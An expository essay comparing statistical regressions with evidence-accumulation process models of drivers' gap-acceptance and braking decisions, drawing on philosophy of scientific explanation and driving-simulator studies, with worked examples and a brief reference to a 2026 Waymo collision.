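# Cognitive process models and statistical models as explanations of human behaviour in safety-critical interactions

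## Two kinds of model of a road user's decision

Most mathematical models of how drivers, pedestrians, air traffic controllers and others make safety-critical decisions are either statistical models or cognitive process models. A statistical model is a formula, such as a regression, that relates features of a situation to the choices people make or the time they take, without describing any mental steps. A cognitive process model specifies the mental steps from perception to action precisely enough for a computer to simulate the behaviour. Psychologists who build process models often hold that these explain behaviour, while statistical models only describe it.

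The dispute matters outside psychology because companies and regulators now rely on models of human drivers. In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had come out from between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board has not yet determined the cause, but its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), gives the car's speed as 17 mph. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that the car had braked to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Nobody can observe that hypothetical driver, and the 14 mph estimate depends heavily on how soon the driver starts to brake, since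 a car at 17 mph covers about three quarters of a metre every tenth of a second.

Regulators have begun to ask the same question of automated vehicles in general. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, which require a system to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Applying this standard to a particular conflict means working out what a competent driver would have done. Waymo (2026) describes two models that it built to do this. NIEON (short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict) models when a person might react to a threat. The newer Reference Driver also simulates how a careful driver's beliefs about other road users change as events unfold, and whether that driver then brakes, swerves or does both.

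An average response time can hide the slow responses that end in crashes. Two groups of drivers may both take one second on average to react to a hazard, while drivers in only one group occasionally take three seconds. Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, a review of modelling work on air traffic control, driving and similar tasks, that a rash decision can be as hazardous as slow detection. A useful model therefore has to give the whole spread of response times.

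### A left turn as a pair of regressions

A driver has stopped at an intersection and wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. The car is 120 metres away and moving at 24 metres per second, so its time-to-arrival, the time it needs to reach the point of possible conflict, is five seconds. The driver must decide whether to go or wait, a decision traffic researchers call gap acceptance.

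The usual statistical model makes the log-odds of going a weighted sum of the two quantities:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁ · TTA + b₂ · d

Here p is the probability of going, TTA the time-to-arrival in seconds and d the distance in metres. Log-odds can take any value, so the weighted sum never pushes p below 0 or above 1. Suppose b₀ is −7, b₁ is 1 and b₂ is 0.02 (invented values, chosen for easy arithmetic). For the car in the example the sum is 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% chance of going. If the same car at the same distance were six seconds away, the sum would be 1.4 and the chance 80%. Each extra second multiplies the odds of going by e, about 2.7, whatever the odds were before. The ratio of the weights means that an extra 50 metres of distance has the same effect as an extra second.

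A second regression covers the time the driver takes to press the accelerator:

RT = c₀ + c₁ · TTA + c₂ · d + error

Its coefficients are even easier to interpret, because each is an amount of time added or subtracted. For example, the equation for braking time in *A Comparative Study of Accident Risk Related to Speech-Based and Handheld Texting* starts from 1.07 seconds and adds 0.09 seconds if the driver is typing a simple message by hand, or 0.15 seconds if the message is complex.

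In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula fitted this pair of regressions to left turns in a driving simulator, with extra terms that let individual drivers differ from the average. They could fit the second regression only to the cases where the driver went, because a driver who decides to wait does nothing visible at that moment and so there is no decision time to record.

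The two equations have no parts in common, so c₁ can be large, small or negative whatever the value of b₁. Neither equation represents anything that happens between the oncoming car coming into view and the foot moving.

### The same turn as accumulating evidence

A process model has to describe what happens during that interval. Evidence accumulation models assume that the driver's information is noisy and that the driver samples it for a while before committing. Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, compares the process to a tug-of-war, in which samples pull one way or the other until one side has enough of a lead. The mathematics goes back to a procedure that Abraham Wald published in 1945 for deciding between two hypotheses from noisy data, which cognitive scientists later applied to human choices.

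Let x be the running total of evidence, with positive values favouring going and negative values favouring waiting. Over a very short time dt it changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

The number v is the drift, the average rate and direction in which evidence accumulates. The second term is noise, where dW is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance dt, and s sets the size of the noise. Over a very short interval, the noise is much larger than the drift. With v at 0.2 and s at 1, the drift adds 0.002 in a hundredth of a second, while the random step is typically about 0.1. But the drift's contribution grows in proportion to time, and the noise only with the square root of time, so the longer a driver looks, the better the accumulated evidence reflects the actual gap.

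The driver stops sampling when x reaches a boundary, +a for going or −a for waiting. A more distant boundary makes decisions slower but makes noise less likely to cause a wrong one, so psychologists usually interpret it as caution. The starting point, z, is the value of x before sampling begins. It is zero for a neutral driver, while a driver who leans towards going before judging the oncoming car starts above zero and needs less evidence to go. Part of any response time is not spent deciding, because the eyes and brain must register the car and the foot must move. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) gives 0.1 to 0.5 seconds as typical for this non-decision time. The response time is the non-decision time plus the time x takes to reach a boundary.

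To simulate one left turn, a computer starts x at z, adds the drift and a random step every millisecond or so, records which boundary x crosses and when, and adds the non-decision time to the crossing time. Each run gives a choice and a response time. Thousands of runs give a probability of going and a distribution of response times, including the long tail of slow ones.

Evidence has no natural unit, as Krajbich explains, so multiplying the drift, the boundaries and the noise by the same constant has no observable effect. Researchers therefore usually fix the noise, s, by convention and estimate the other parameters. From here on, s is 1.

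In the simplest case, with x starting at zero and a drift that stays constant during the decision, the log-odds of going come to exactly 2av. Now let the drift depend on the gap:

v = α (TTA + β · d − θ)

where α is the driver's sensitivity to the gap, β the weight of distance relative to time, and θ the level at which the evidence favours neither response. Put this into 2av and the result is the choice regression again, with b₁ equal to 2aα. So the regression weight on time-to-arrival mixes two properties of the driver: how strongly the gap drives the evidence, and how much evidence the driver wants.

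For example, one imaginary driver has a sensitivity of 0.5 and boundaries at ±1, and a second, less cautious driver has a sensitivity of 0.71 and boundaries at ±0.7. For both, 2aα is 1, β is 0.02 and θ is 7, which reproduces the invented regression above. They therefore have the same choice probabilities at every gap, and no amount of data on their choices could tell them apart. Their average decision times, given by (a/v) · tanh(av), do differ. For the oncoming car in the example, the average is 0.99 seconds for the cautious driver and 0.48 for the other. If the less cautious driver's non-decision time were half a second longer, the two average response times would be almost equal, but the cautious driver's times would still vary more. Fitting the whole distribution of response times can therefore separate causes that have the same effect on the average.

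Real gaps shrink while the driver looks at them. In one second the oncoming car comes 24 metres closer and its time-to-arrival drops from five seconds to four. With the first driver's numbers, the drift favours going for only about the first quarter of a second, after which it favours waiting. Zgonnikov and colleagues therefore recalculate the drift at every moment from the current time-to-arrival and distance. They also let the boundaries close in as the car approaches, according to

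b(t) = ± b₀ / (1 + exp(−k (TTA(t) − τ)))

so that the driver needs nearly the full b₀ of evidence when the car is far off in time, half of it when the time-to-arrival equals τ, and hardly any when the car is almost there. The constant k sets how abruptly the change comes. The reasoning is that a driver with little time left must commit on less. It has a consequence for timing: with fixed boundaries a longer gap should make "go" decisions quicker, since the evidence is stronger, whereas with closing boundaries it can make them slower, since the driver can afford to wait for more. Simulator experiments can check which of these happens.

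Their complete model has eight parameters to estimate, including the mean and spread of the non-decision time. The two regressions, in the simple form given above, have seven. The process model is hardly more complex by that count, but it has to predict choices and times jointly from its eight parameters.

### When the only question is when

Suppose the turning driver misjudges the gap and blocks the lane. If we ignore swerving, the oncoming driver can only brake, so a model only needs to predict when. A diffusion model with a single boundary does this. Evidence builds up from zero and the driver responds when it reaches the boundary, a, so the model predicts a response time but no choice. Ratcliff and Strayer, in *Modeling Simple Driving Tasks with a One-Boundary Diffusion Model*, applied it to drivers in a simulator who had to brake when the car ahead did. They describe decision time as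 a distance (the boundary) divided by a speed (the drift).

When only one kind of response is possible, the data determine fewer of a model's parameters. Ratcliff and Strayer let the drift vary from one occasion to the next, which gives the model its long tail of slow responses. The data can then fix only two of three quantities (the average drift, its variation and the boundary), so only the ratios between them are meaningful. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether data can determine a model's parameters or tell two models apart. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026), a review of accumulation models in traffic, describes another instance. With a single boundary, raising the starting point has the same effect as lowering the boundary, because only the distance between them matters.

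Looming, the growth of an approaching object's image on the retina, is a natural source of evidence for the oncoming driver. In an accumulation model, the driver brakes once enough of this evidence has built up. In a simpler threshold model, the driver brakes as soon as looming exceeds a fixed level, perhaps after a fixed delay for moving the foot. A signal that stays just below that level eventually triggers braking in the accumulation model but never does in the threshold model.

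Threshold and accumulator models also make different predictions when looming grows at different rates. If looming rises linearly from zero at rate k, with no noise or delays, a threshold model has the driver brake at the same looming level whatever the rate. An accumulator that adds up looming until the total reaches a has the driver brake when looming is √(2ak), so looming at braking doubles if it grows four times as fast. However, a threshold followed by a fixed delay also gives higher looming at braking when growth is faster, because looming keeps rising during the delay. A researcher therefore needs data from several growth rates to tell a delayed threshold from an accumulator.

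A threshold model is also a process model, because it describes a mental step that a computer can simulate. Findings that people do not accumulate evidence would therefore count against accumulation models but not against other process models.

### The claim as its proponents state it

Zgonnikov and colleagues write that existing gap-acceptance models "typically describe what information drivers use" and predict what drivers decide, but that researchers know little about how drivers process that information to reach a decision. They think understanding this process should lead to predictions that hold in more situations, including ones where the traffic changes while the driver is still deciding.

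Boag and colleagues go further, stating that cognitive models "explain how unobserved cognitive processes" give rise to visible behaviour, and that accumulation models can reveal differences that an analysis of average response times and error rates cannot. For example, one person may be fast but inaccurate and another slow but accurate. The second may demand more evidence as a strategy, or may take in information well but move slowly. Boag and colleagues interpret the drift as the efficiency of information processing. In their account, the remedy for a controller's errors is a better interface if the cause is a poor display, training if it is a bad strategy, and a change in how the work is organised if it is overload. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, likewise describe their model as translating accuracy and response times into components of cognitive processing.

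Both comparisons use fairly weak alternatives to the process model. Boag and colleagues compare it with averages and error rates, and Zgonnikov and colleagues compare it with models that predict only the final choice. But a statistical model can also describe the full distribution of response times, or let the probability of going change from moment to moment as the gap closes. Fitting the slow tail would not distinguish the process model from a statistical model of this kind. The case for the process model would then depend on two claims that are harder to establish, that drift and boundary correspond to something in the driver and that a model built from them keeps working in situations it was not fitted to.

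## What it takes for a model to explain a decision

Whether a regression explains a driver's choice or merely describes it depends partly on what counts as an explanation. In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that scientists explain an event by deducing it from a general law and the conditions at the time, and this became the standard account. The gap-acceptance regression does well on that account, because anyone who knows the oncoming car's time-to-arrival and distance can work out how likely the driver was to go.

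Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, argues that this answer fails for psychology, where a law states only what happens. Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, but nobody thinks the formula explains why hydrogen emits them. Psychologists call most of their laws "effects". In the McGurk effect, for example, people hear a consonant like the one a speaker's mouth appears to make. Naming the effect does not explain why they hear it. "Drivers are more likely to turn when the gap is longer" is a law of this kind, so for Cummins a theory of gap acceptance has to explain it.

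Cummins also separates explanation from prediction. People predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and Newton's explanation did not improve the predictions. Conversely, physicists understand the forces on a falling leaf but cannot predict its path.

For Cummins, an explanation breaks an ability down into simpler abilities and the order in which they operate, much as an assembly line breaks production down into unskilled tasks. An accumulation model does this by breaking the judgement of a gap into taking a sample, adding it to a total and comparing the total with a boundary, each of which is far simpler than judging a gap. But in the left-turn model of Zgonnikov and colleagues, the drift is a weighted sum of time-to-arrival and distance, which amounts to a small regression inside the process model. The model does not explain how the eyes and brain turn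 the sight of an approaching car into that sum.

### Causes without a mechanism

Critics of statistical models often say that they only find correlations. That is wrong about regressions on experimental data.

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, holds that an explanation describes how one thing would change if someone manipulated another. The manipulation must be an intervention, his term for a change to one variable that affects the outcome only through that variable. A barometer reading predicts storms, but if someone repeatedly set the dial at random and nailed it in place, the readings would no longer correlate with storms, so the reading does not explain the storm. Random assignment is a good way to intervene because a random draw is unrelated to the other causes of the outcome.

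The simulator experiment by Zgonnikov and colleagues meets this standard. Each time a participant stopped to turn left, the computer randomly picked the oncoming car's distance (90, 120 or 150 metres) and its time away (four, five or six seconds). A participant's mood, skill or impatience did not affect the draw, so it cannot account for the link between gap and choice. The regression estimates what the same drivers would have done with a different gap, which is an explanation in Woodward's sense.

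The experiment still does not show which feature of the approaching car the drivers responded to. Speed is distance divided by time, so at 120 metres, raising time-to-arrival from four seconds to six also lowers speed from 30 metres per second to 20. No experiment with a car at constant speed can vary one of the three quantities while holding the other two fixed. The regression coefficient for time-to-arrival is causal, but drivers may be using time, speed or some mixture of the two.

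*Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) distinguishes explaining an event by its causal history from explaining a regularity by its inner workings, which helps describe what such a regression can and cannot do. If someone heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops, the ideal gas law helps explain why it popped, because temperature is a cause and the law relates it to volume. But the motion of molecules explains why gases expand when heated, while the law only restates mathematically that they do.

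In the left-turn example, the regression explains why the driver went. The gap was six seconds, and at four she would probably have waited. It does not explain why a longer gap makes drivers more likely to go, and the proponents of process models are right about that. I would go further than some of them and say that no amount of randomised data would change this, because an experiment that varies only the gap and records only the choice provides no information about how the gap affects the choice.

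Process models have the opposite weakness, because specifying mental steps does not identify causes in observational data. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, observes that social scientists mostly test causal theories with regressions on such data, and justify this by saying that the theory supplies the causality. The causal claims of a process model fitted to ordinary traffic data likewise depend on its theory.

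A model can reproduce drivers' decisions exactly and still mispredict them when conditions change. Suppose every gap in traffic is four seconds at rush hour and six at midday. An unhurried driver accepts a five-second gap half the time, and each extra second adds 1 to the log-odds of accepting. Rush-hour drivers are in a hurry, which adds another 1 to the log-odds, so 50% of drivers accept at rush hour and 73% at midday. A regression on the gap alone reproduces both figures exactly with a weight of 0.5 per second, half the true effect. An accumulation model with boundaries at ±1 also reproduces them, with a sensitivity of 0.25 where the true value is 0.5. If hurry acts on the drift, this model also reproduces the response times. If a traffic engineer then changes the signals so that rush-hour gaps last six seconds, 88% of the hurried drivers will accept them, but both models predict 73%.

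### What a mechanism adds

If we can identify causes without knowing their mechanisms, knowing a mechanism must be useful for something else. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) defends mechanisms on practical grounds: someone who knows why a relation holds also knows when it will fail. He illustrates this with Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. Povinelli then put a small trap in the bottom of the tube. Only three of seven animals learned to avoid it, and they seem to have relied on a crude rule of inserting the stick at the end farther from the peanut. When he turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept following the rule. The rule had predicted success well, but the animals did not understand why it worked.

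A model of mental steps has this advantage only if people actually go through those steps. Craver calls a model that merely could produce the behaviour a "how-possibly" model, and one that describes the parts actually at work a "how-actually" model. A slide rule, for example, multiplies numbers correctly, but most people do not multiply that way. Craver also warns about filler terms, words such as "process" or "represent" that stand in for an activity nobody has identified. "Evidence" and "attention" can be filler terms in accumulation models. Boag and colleagues treat the accumulation rate as a measure of attention when the stimulus stays the same. The explanation is circular if slow responses are the only sign that attention fell, so it is informative only when something else also indicates the fall.

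In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver stated the requirement as a rule in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*: a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. For the left turn, drift and boundary would have to correspond to something in the driver, and the equation linking them would have to correspond to a real causal relation.

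Philosophers of science disagree about how much detail the rule requires. Lauren Ross reads Kaplan and Craver as claiming that a model explains more as it includes more mechanistic detail. Siegel and Craver deny this and say that a model need only reveal some of the mechanism. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* argues that a cognitive model can meet Craver's own standards for a good model without matching any identifiable parts of the brain. Cummins gives the example of a cook, whose ability to bake a cake breaks down into other abilities of the whole cook, such as mixing and measuring, none of which belongs to a particular organ.

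For road safety, the milder requirement seems to be enough. To predict whether a warning sound will speed up braking, an engineer needs to know whether drivers accumulate evidence and whether the sound adds to it, but not which neurons are involved. Woodward's account does not settle which level of explanation is best, since relations between gaps and choices, between drift rates and response times, and between neurons can all hold under intervention. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's theory constrains the choice of variables too little to show that abstract explanations are ever the best ones.

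### Why and how

Another kind of explanation concerns goals and does not need to describe the steps that lead to a decision. A driver turning left wants to get across soon and without a collision, sees the oncoming car imperfectly, and has a few seconds to decide. These facts alone suggest that a driver who is late for work should accept shorter gaps, whatever mental process produces the decision.

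The neuroscientist David Marr put this difference into a widely used scheme of three levels. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves and why, the algorithmic level concerns the steps it uses to solve it, and the implementation level concerns the physical machinery. Researchers usually place process models at the algorithmic level. *Why* explanations belong to the computational level, and *Function-Theoretic Explanation and Neural Mechanisms* describes a version common in cognitive neuroscience, in which the theorist names a mathematical function that the brain computes and shows how computing it in the normal environment amounts to having the ability being explained. The environment matters because a rule such as "Go if the car is more than five seconds away" is sensible where oncoming cars keep a steady speed but dangerous where they accelerate.

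A good explanation of why people decide as they do is compatible with many accounts of how they do it, though it may favour one. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, for choosing between two hypotheses from a stream of independent observations, accumulating evidence to a fixed boundary needs the fewest observations on average for given error rates. So a driver who wants to decide quickly and accurately has a reason to accumulate evidence. But the proof assumes that the quality of the evidence stays constant, whereas an approaching car gives better evidence as it gets closer. The proof also does not show that people decide in the optimal way.

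A regression can also be read as an explanation of *why* drivers choose as they do. Economists derive the same logistic equation by assuming that each person picks the option they value more, and that part of that value looks random to the analyst. The weights then express how much drivers care about each second or metre. This is a theory of drivers' goals, but it does not describe the mental steps behind their decisions.

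### One choice curve, two drivers

The logistic equation can also be derived from the accumulation model, as the log-odds formula in the previous section indicated. The short derivation shows exactly how much a choice can reveal about the process behind it.

Divide time into tiny steps of length dt. At each step the evidence x moves up or down by δ = s√dt. To give an average movement of v dt, the chance of an upward step has to be

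p = ½ (1 + v√dt / s)

A driver who starts at zero and ends at +a has taken a/δ more upward steps than downward ones. Now reverse every step of that path. The mirror image ends at −a after the same length of time, and its probability differs only because a/δ upward steps have become downward steps. Every path to "go" therefore has a mirror image among the paths to "wait", and the ratio of their probabilities is always the same:

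P(go) / P(wait) = (p / (1 − p))^(a/δ)

When dt is very small, log(p / (1 − p)) is close to 2v√dt / s. Multiplying by a/δ, which is a / (s√dt), cancels the time step and leaves log-odds of 2av/s². In other words,

P(go) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

When the drift depends on the gap, the drift-diffusion model gives the same choice probabilities as the choice regression. The match is exact only if the drift is constant during each decision, the boundaries are fixed and the starting point is neutral, so the fuller left-turn model's predictions differ from the regression's.

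The average decision time follows from the same result. The noise averages to zero, and stopping at a boundary cannot change that, because the driver stops without knowing the steps still to come. The average value of x at the end must therefore equal the drift multiplied by the average decision time. It also equals a · P(go) − a · P(wait), which works out as a · tanh(av/s²). Dividing by v gives the formula for the average decision time used earlier:

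mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av/s²)

The two drivers in the previous section made the same choices but took different times to decide. A second pair faces the same gap with s = 1, and their decision times differ more. Driver A has boundaries at ±1 and a drift of 0.8, while driver B has boundaries at ±1.5 and a drift of 0.533. B therefore takes in the situation less efficiently but requires more evidence before deciding.

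| | Boundary (a) | Drift (v) | Chance of going | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 1 | 0.8 | 83% | 0.83 s |
| Driver B | 1.5 | 0.533 | 83% | 1.87 s |
| Driver B, hurried | 1 | 0.533 | 74% | 0.91 s |

A modest number of response times would distinguish A from B, because the average decision times differ by more than a second and ordinary non-decision times are too short to hide that difference.

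The difference matters when the situation changes. If a queue of honking cars makes B lower their boundaries to match A's, B's chance of going falls to 74%, while A's stays at 83%. A regression on their earlier choices would have made the same forecast for both drivers.

Cummins compares two machines that multiply. One works digit by digit, as children learn at school, and the other adds the same number over and over. They give identical answers, but the second takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12. The timing is of no interest in itself, but it distinguishes the two methods. Cummins then adds a third machine, which calculates how long the repeated-addition machine would have taken and delays its answers to match. An observer could detect the delay by disabling it separately, or by giving the machine numbers so large that calculating the delay takes too long. Response times can therefore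 narrow down the possible processes but not identify a single one. There are also proofs that quite different models of decisions can produce the same response times.

Choices are even weaker evidence of accumulation. A driver could accumulate nothing, take one noisy look at the gap, and go whenever it seems longer than some fixed length. If the errors in that look follow a logistic distribution, the choice curve is again exactly logistic.

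### Measuring a driver or modelling one

Recording response times is not enough to test a process model. Driver B's 83% and 1.87 seconds determine the boundary a and the drift v. The 83% gives av = 0.8 and the time gives a/v = 2.82. Multiplying the two gives a² = 2.25, so a is 1.5. But with two observations and two unknowns, any percentage between 0 and 100 and any decision time would have produced some boundary and some drift, so these data could not have shown the model to be wrong.

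Jarecki, Tan and Jenny (2020), in *A framework for building cognitive process models*, call a model of this type a measurement model because its inner quantities are estimated from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. They wrote the framework partly because the field had no agreed definition of a process model. When they asked 62 researchers, mostly professors and postdocs, which of 116 models were process models, agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0.60 counts as good. Marr's scheme did not help much. Of the 38 respondents who knew it, 20 thought the algorithmic level clarified what a process model is and 16 thought it did not.

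Their own definition of a process model has five parts. The model needs a stated scope, meaning what its variables stand for and at what level of detail. It needs at least one intermediate stage between the input and the behaviour. That stage has to be compatible with what psychologists know about mental capacities and yield predictions that data can test. The model also has to be separable, meaning that it predicts the intermediate stage from the input alone, without using the observed behaviour.

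A regression from gap to choice has no intermediate stage, so it does not explain the decision. Neither does cumulative prospect theory, an account of how people value gambles, because it multiplies subjective payoffs by subjective probabilities without specifying the order of any mental steps. Whether an accumulation model explains a decision depends on how researchers set the drift. If they fit a separate drift to each experimental condition, the model is close to a measurement model. If the drift depends on features of the situation, as it does on time-to-arrival and distance in the left-turn model, a few parameters have to account for choices and response times at every gap, and the data can contradict the model. Many claims that accumulation models explain behaviour rest on fits with a separate drift for each condition, which deserve less credit.

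Jarecki and colleagues give examples of models that predicted people's choices correctly but failed tests of the process behind them. One is the priority heuristic, a rule for choosing between gambles. It checks reasons one at a time and stops at the first decisive one, so it predicts faster choices when the first reason is decisive. Experiments supported its predictions about what people chose, but not about how long they took.

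Early accumulation models had a similar problem. By the mirror-image argument, each path to "go" has a counterpart of equal length that leads to "wait", so the simplest model predicts that both responses take equally long. But in laboratory tasks, where one response is correct, people's errors tend to be faster than their correct answers. Modellers responded by letting the starting point vary between decisions, so that some decisions start close to the wrong boundary and reach it quickly. Boag and colleagues include this variability in their standard account. The change was sensible, but because it was made to fit fast errors, fitting them is not evidence for the model. Gap acceptance can't test the prediction of equal response times anyway, because only decisions to go have a response time.

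### Predicting as if

Many economists would reject the demand that a model describe real mental steps. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory should be judged by its predictions, and that unrealistic assumptions don't count against it. We can predict an expert billiards player's shots well by assuming the player shoots as if solving the equations of motion, although the player doesn't solve them. On this view, a regression that forecasts which drivers will turn is a good theory of turning, even though drivers don't compute log-odds.

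Shmueli provides some support for this by showing that a false model can predict better than the true one. The expected error of a prediction has three parts: irreducible noise, bias from a wrong model, and variance from estimating parameters with limited data. A model closer to the truth reduces the bias but may increase the variance by more.

Suppose that a typical difference in distance changes response time by 0.03 seconds, while response times vary by 0.5 seconds for other reasons. In a regression fitted to 100 turns, including distance adds about 0.5²/100 = 0.0025 to the squared error, while leaving it out adds 0.03² = 0.0009. The model that wrongly omits distance therefore predicts better. The true model predicts better only with more than roughly 280 turns. So a process model may be true even if a machine-learned or very simple model predicts better, and predicting better does not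 show that a process model is true.

Shmueli also values prediction because it can expose a theory's faults. A predictive model either forecasts accurately or does not, whereas researchers can never confirm an explanatory model and find it harder to contradict. She also suggests comparing a theory's predictions with those of the best available predictive model. If the theory's predictions are much less accurate, it has missed something in the behaviour.

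The reply to Friedman is that whether a model predicts well depends on what it is used to predict. An as-if model can predict choices very well without predicting response times, which are most of what matters when a driver brakes. It may predict well only in the conditions that produced its data, like the chimpanzees' rule. The as-if defence also assumes that someone can check the predictions. Nobody can check how an attentive human would have braked in the Santa Monica collision, so confidence in that estimate has to come from tests in similar situations or from reasons to think that the model captures how people react.

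Friedman's position is reasonable for forecasting how many cars will turn at a familiar junction next month, but it is much weaker for a new junction, a new warning system or a hypothetical driver.

### Three tests

These arguments suggest three things to look for in the evidence on drivers, controllers and others.

**Does the model predict patterns it was not fitted to?** A model fitted to choices might also predict response times, or one fitted to average response times might predict the slowest ones. Researchers have to fix the parameters before testing these predictions, or success shows only that the model is flexible. A statistical model can pass this test too, but with separate regressions for choices and response times, fitting one gives no prediction for the other.

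**Does a change in the situation change the parameter it should?** Fog ought to lower the drift, and hurry ought to bring the boundaries closer. With the table's values, if fog cuts driver A's drift from 0.8 to 0.533, A goes 74% of the time, as the hurried driver B does. But A now takes 0.91 seconds, which is slower than before, whereas hurry made B faster. If a fit put A's change in the boundary, that would count against reading the boundary as caution, unless fog also makes drivers more cautious, as it may well do. The test therefore works best with manipulations that plausibly affect only one parameter, and with predictions made before fitting the model.

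**Does the model predict the effect of an intervention?** Researchers can fit a model to data from one set of conditions, change something that did not vary in those data, and compare the result with the model's forecast. Woodward treats the stability of a relation as a matter of degree, so the useful finding is how far conditions can move from the original ones while the model still predicts well. This is the hardest of the three tests for process models, because a regression on the same randomised data can usually make a forecast too, and the process model has to forecast more accurately.

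## Driving-simulator experiments analysed with both kinds of model

Driving simulators are well suited to comparing the two kinds of model because the experimenter can randomise the gaps and time the driver's foot movements to a hundredth of a second. In each of two experiments, one on left turns and one on braking, researchers fitted both a regression and an accumulation model to the same responses.

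### Turning left in front of an oncoming car

The left-turn experiment by Zgonnikov and colleagues had 16 drivers, aged 22 to 34, follow spoken directions through a virtual town. Each made 120 left turns. Each time, the driver had to stop at a line, and at that moment an oncoming car appeared across the intersection at one of nine combinations of distance (90 to 150 metres) and time-to-arrival (four to six seconds). The car then kept a constant speed of between 15 and 37.5 metres per second, depending on the combination. Because the car appeared suddenly, the researchers knew exactly when the driver started to receive evidence, which they could rarely know on a real road. They analysed 1,878 turns, and drivers turned ahead of the car in 47% of them.

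In the choice regression, distance had a weight of 1.4 in the log-odds of going and time-to-arrival a weight of 1.0, on a common scale. Each weight was more than nine times its standard error. The distance effect is worrying for safety, and the reason is clear without a process model. If two cars will both arrive in five seconds, one from 90 metres away at 18 metres per second and the other from 150 metres away at 30, the driver has the same time to clear the intersection in either case. But drivers were more willing to turn in front of the faster car, which would do more harm if it hit them.

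In the response-time regression, drivers who went took slightly longer to press the accelerator when the car's time-to-arrival was longer (t = 4.7), by under 0.03 seconds for each extra second. There was no evidence that distance made a difference (t = −1.4, p = 0.16). The regression does not explain the time-to-arrival effect, which is surprising because a longer gap makes it easier to decide to go, and people usually make easy decisions faster.

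One explanation comes from the eight-parameter accumulation model, in which the boundaries narrow as the time-to-arrival falls. A driver with a time-to-arrival of six seconds therefore has wider boundaries than one with four seconds, and can look for longer before going.

Zgonnikov and colleagues fitted the model to each driver separately and to the group average. It reproduced the response times of all 16 drivers and the choices of most, but fitted one driver's choices poorly. It could also match both drivers who attended mostly to distance and those who hardly used it, though the choice regression also allowed each driver individual weights. On the group data, the model reproduced the full spread of response times in eight of the nine combinations. The ninth, a car 90 metres and four seconds away, had only 11 "go" decisions across all drivers, too few to draw a distribution.

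The most informative result came from two simpler accumulation models with fixed boundaries, one with constant drift and the other with changing drift. Both matched the choices as well as the full model did, as expected from the logistic derivation in the previous section, but neither could produce the rise in response time with time-to-arrival. The case for a shrinking boundary in these data therefore depends on that one small timing effect.

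To check for overfitting, the researchers fitted the model to eight of the nine combinations, predicted the choices and average response times in the ninth, and repeated this for each combination. The predictions still followed the data, though less closely than before. The largest error in predicted response time was for the car 150 metres and four seconds away, which was travelling at 135 km/h. This is a fair check for overfitting but a mild test of generalisation, because each left-out combination used a time and a distance that also appeared in the combinations used for fitting. A regression with straight-line effects of time and distance could also have made forecasts for all nine combinations. The researchers did not test their regressions this way, so the experiment does not show that the accumulation model forecasts better.

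The recordings also lacked response times for the 53% of turns in which the driver waited. Evidence accumulation models normally use the timing of both responses, but here the data constrained the "wait" boundary only through how often drivers waited and how long they took to go in the other turns. The researchers considered asking drivers to press a button when they decided to wait, but rejected the idea because pressing a button is less practised than pressing a pedal, which could lengthen the non-decision time and interfere with the decision.

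Another problem was that some drivers set off and then stopped short. Zgonnikov and colleagues estimate that up to 15% of "go" trials could include such a change of mind, but they cannot distinguish it from inching forward after deciding to wait. An accumulation model of this type ends at the first boundary it reaches, so it cannot represent a driver who commits and then reconsiders.

### Braking behind a car that slows

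Xue, Markkula and colleagues (2018), in *Using perceptual cues for brake response to a lead vehicle*, gave 46 drivers a simpler task in which braking was the only sensible response. Each driver followed a car along a straight rural road and was not allowed to overtake. The car ahead braked nine times over three drives, at 2, 4 or 6 m/s² from high, medium or low speed (very roughly 60, 40 and 20 km/h). Drivers chose their own following distance. The researchers discarded cases where the driver was more than 3.5 seconds behind, which left 336 braking responses.

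The regression gave each driver a separate baseline response time. It started from 1.20 seconds, subtracted 0.05 seconds for every extra m/s² of braking by the car ahead, and added 0.02 seconds for every extra metre of distance. Drivers also responded a little sooner at higher speeds. All three effects were statistically clear, but together they explained only about a third of the variation in response times. Even after allowing for differences between drivers, response times typically differed from the regression's predictions by 0.36 seconds.

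Xue and colleagues were dissatisfied with this regression because drivers cannot see metres or m/s² directly. Drivers see looming, which the researchers measured both as the rate at which the lead car's image grows and as that rate divided by the image's current size. The second measure, which I will call relative looming (its technical name is inverse tau), is approximately the closing speed divided by the distance.

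For each measure they built a threshold model, in which the driver brakes as soon as looming plus some random noise exceeds a fixed level. They also built an accumulator, in which a running total A changes at the rate

dA/dt = K · L(t) − M + noise

and the driver brakes when A reaches 1. Here L(t) is the looming at time t, K is the driver's sensitivity to it, and M is a constant that covers everything else speaking for or against braking. A further version gave the total an extra push from the lead car's brake lights, but only on some occasions, as if drivers sometimes ignored the lights.

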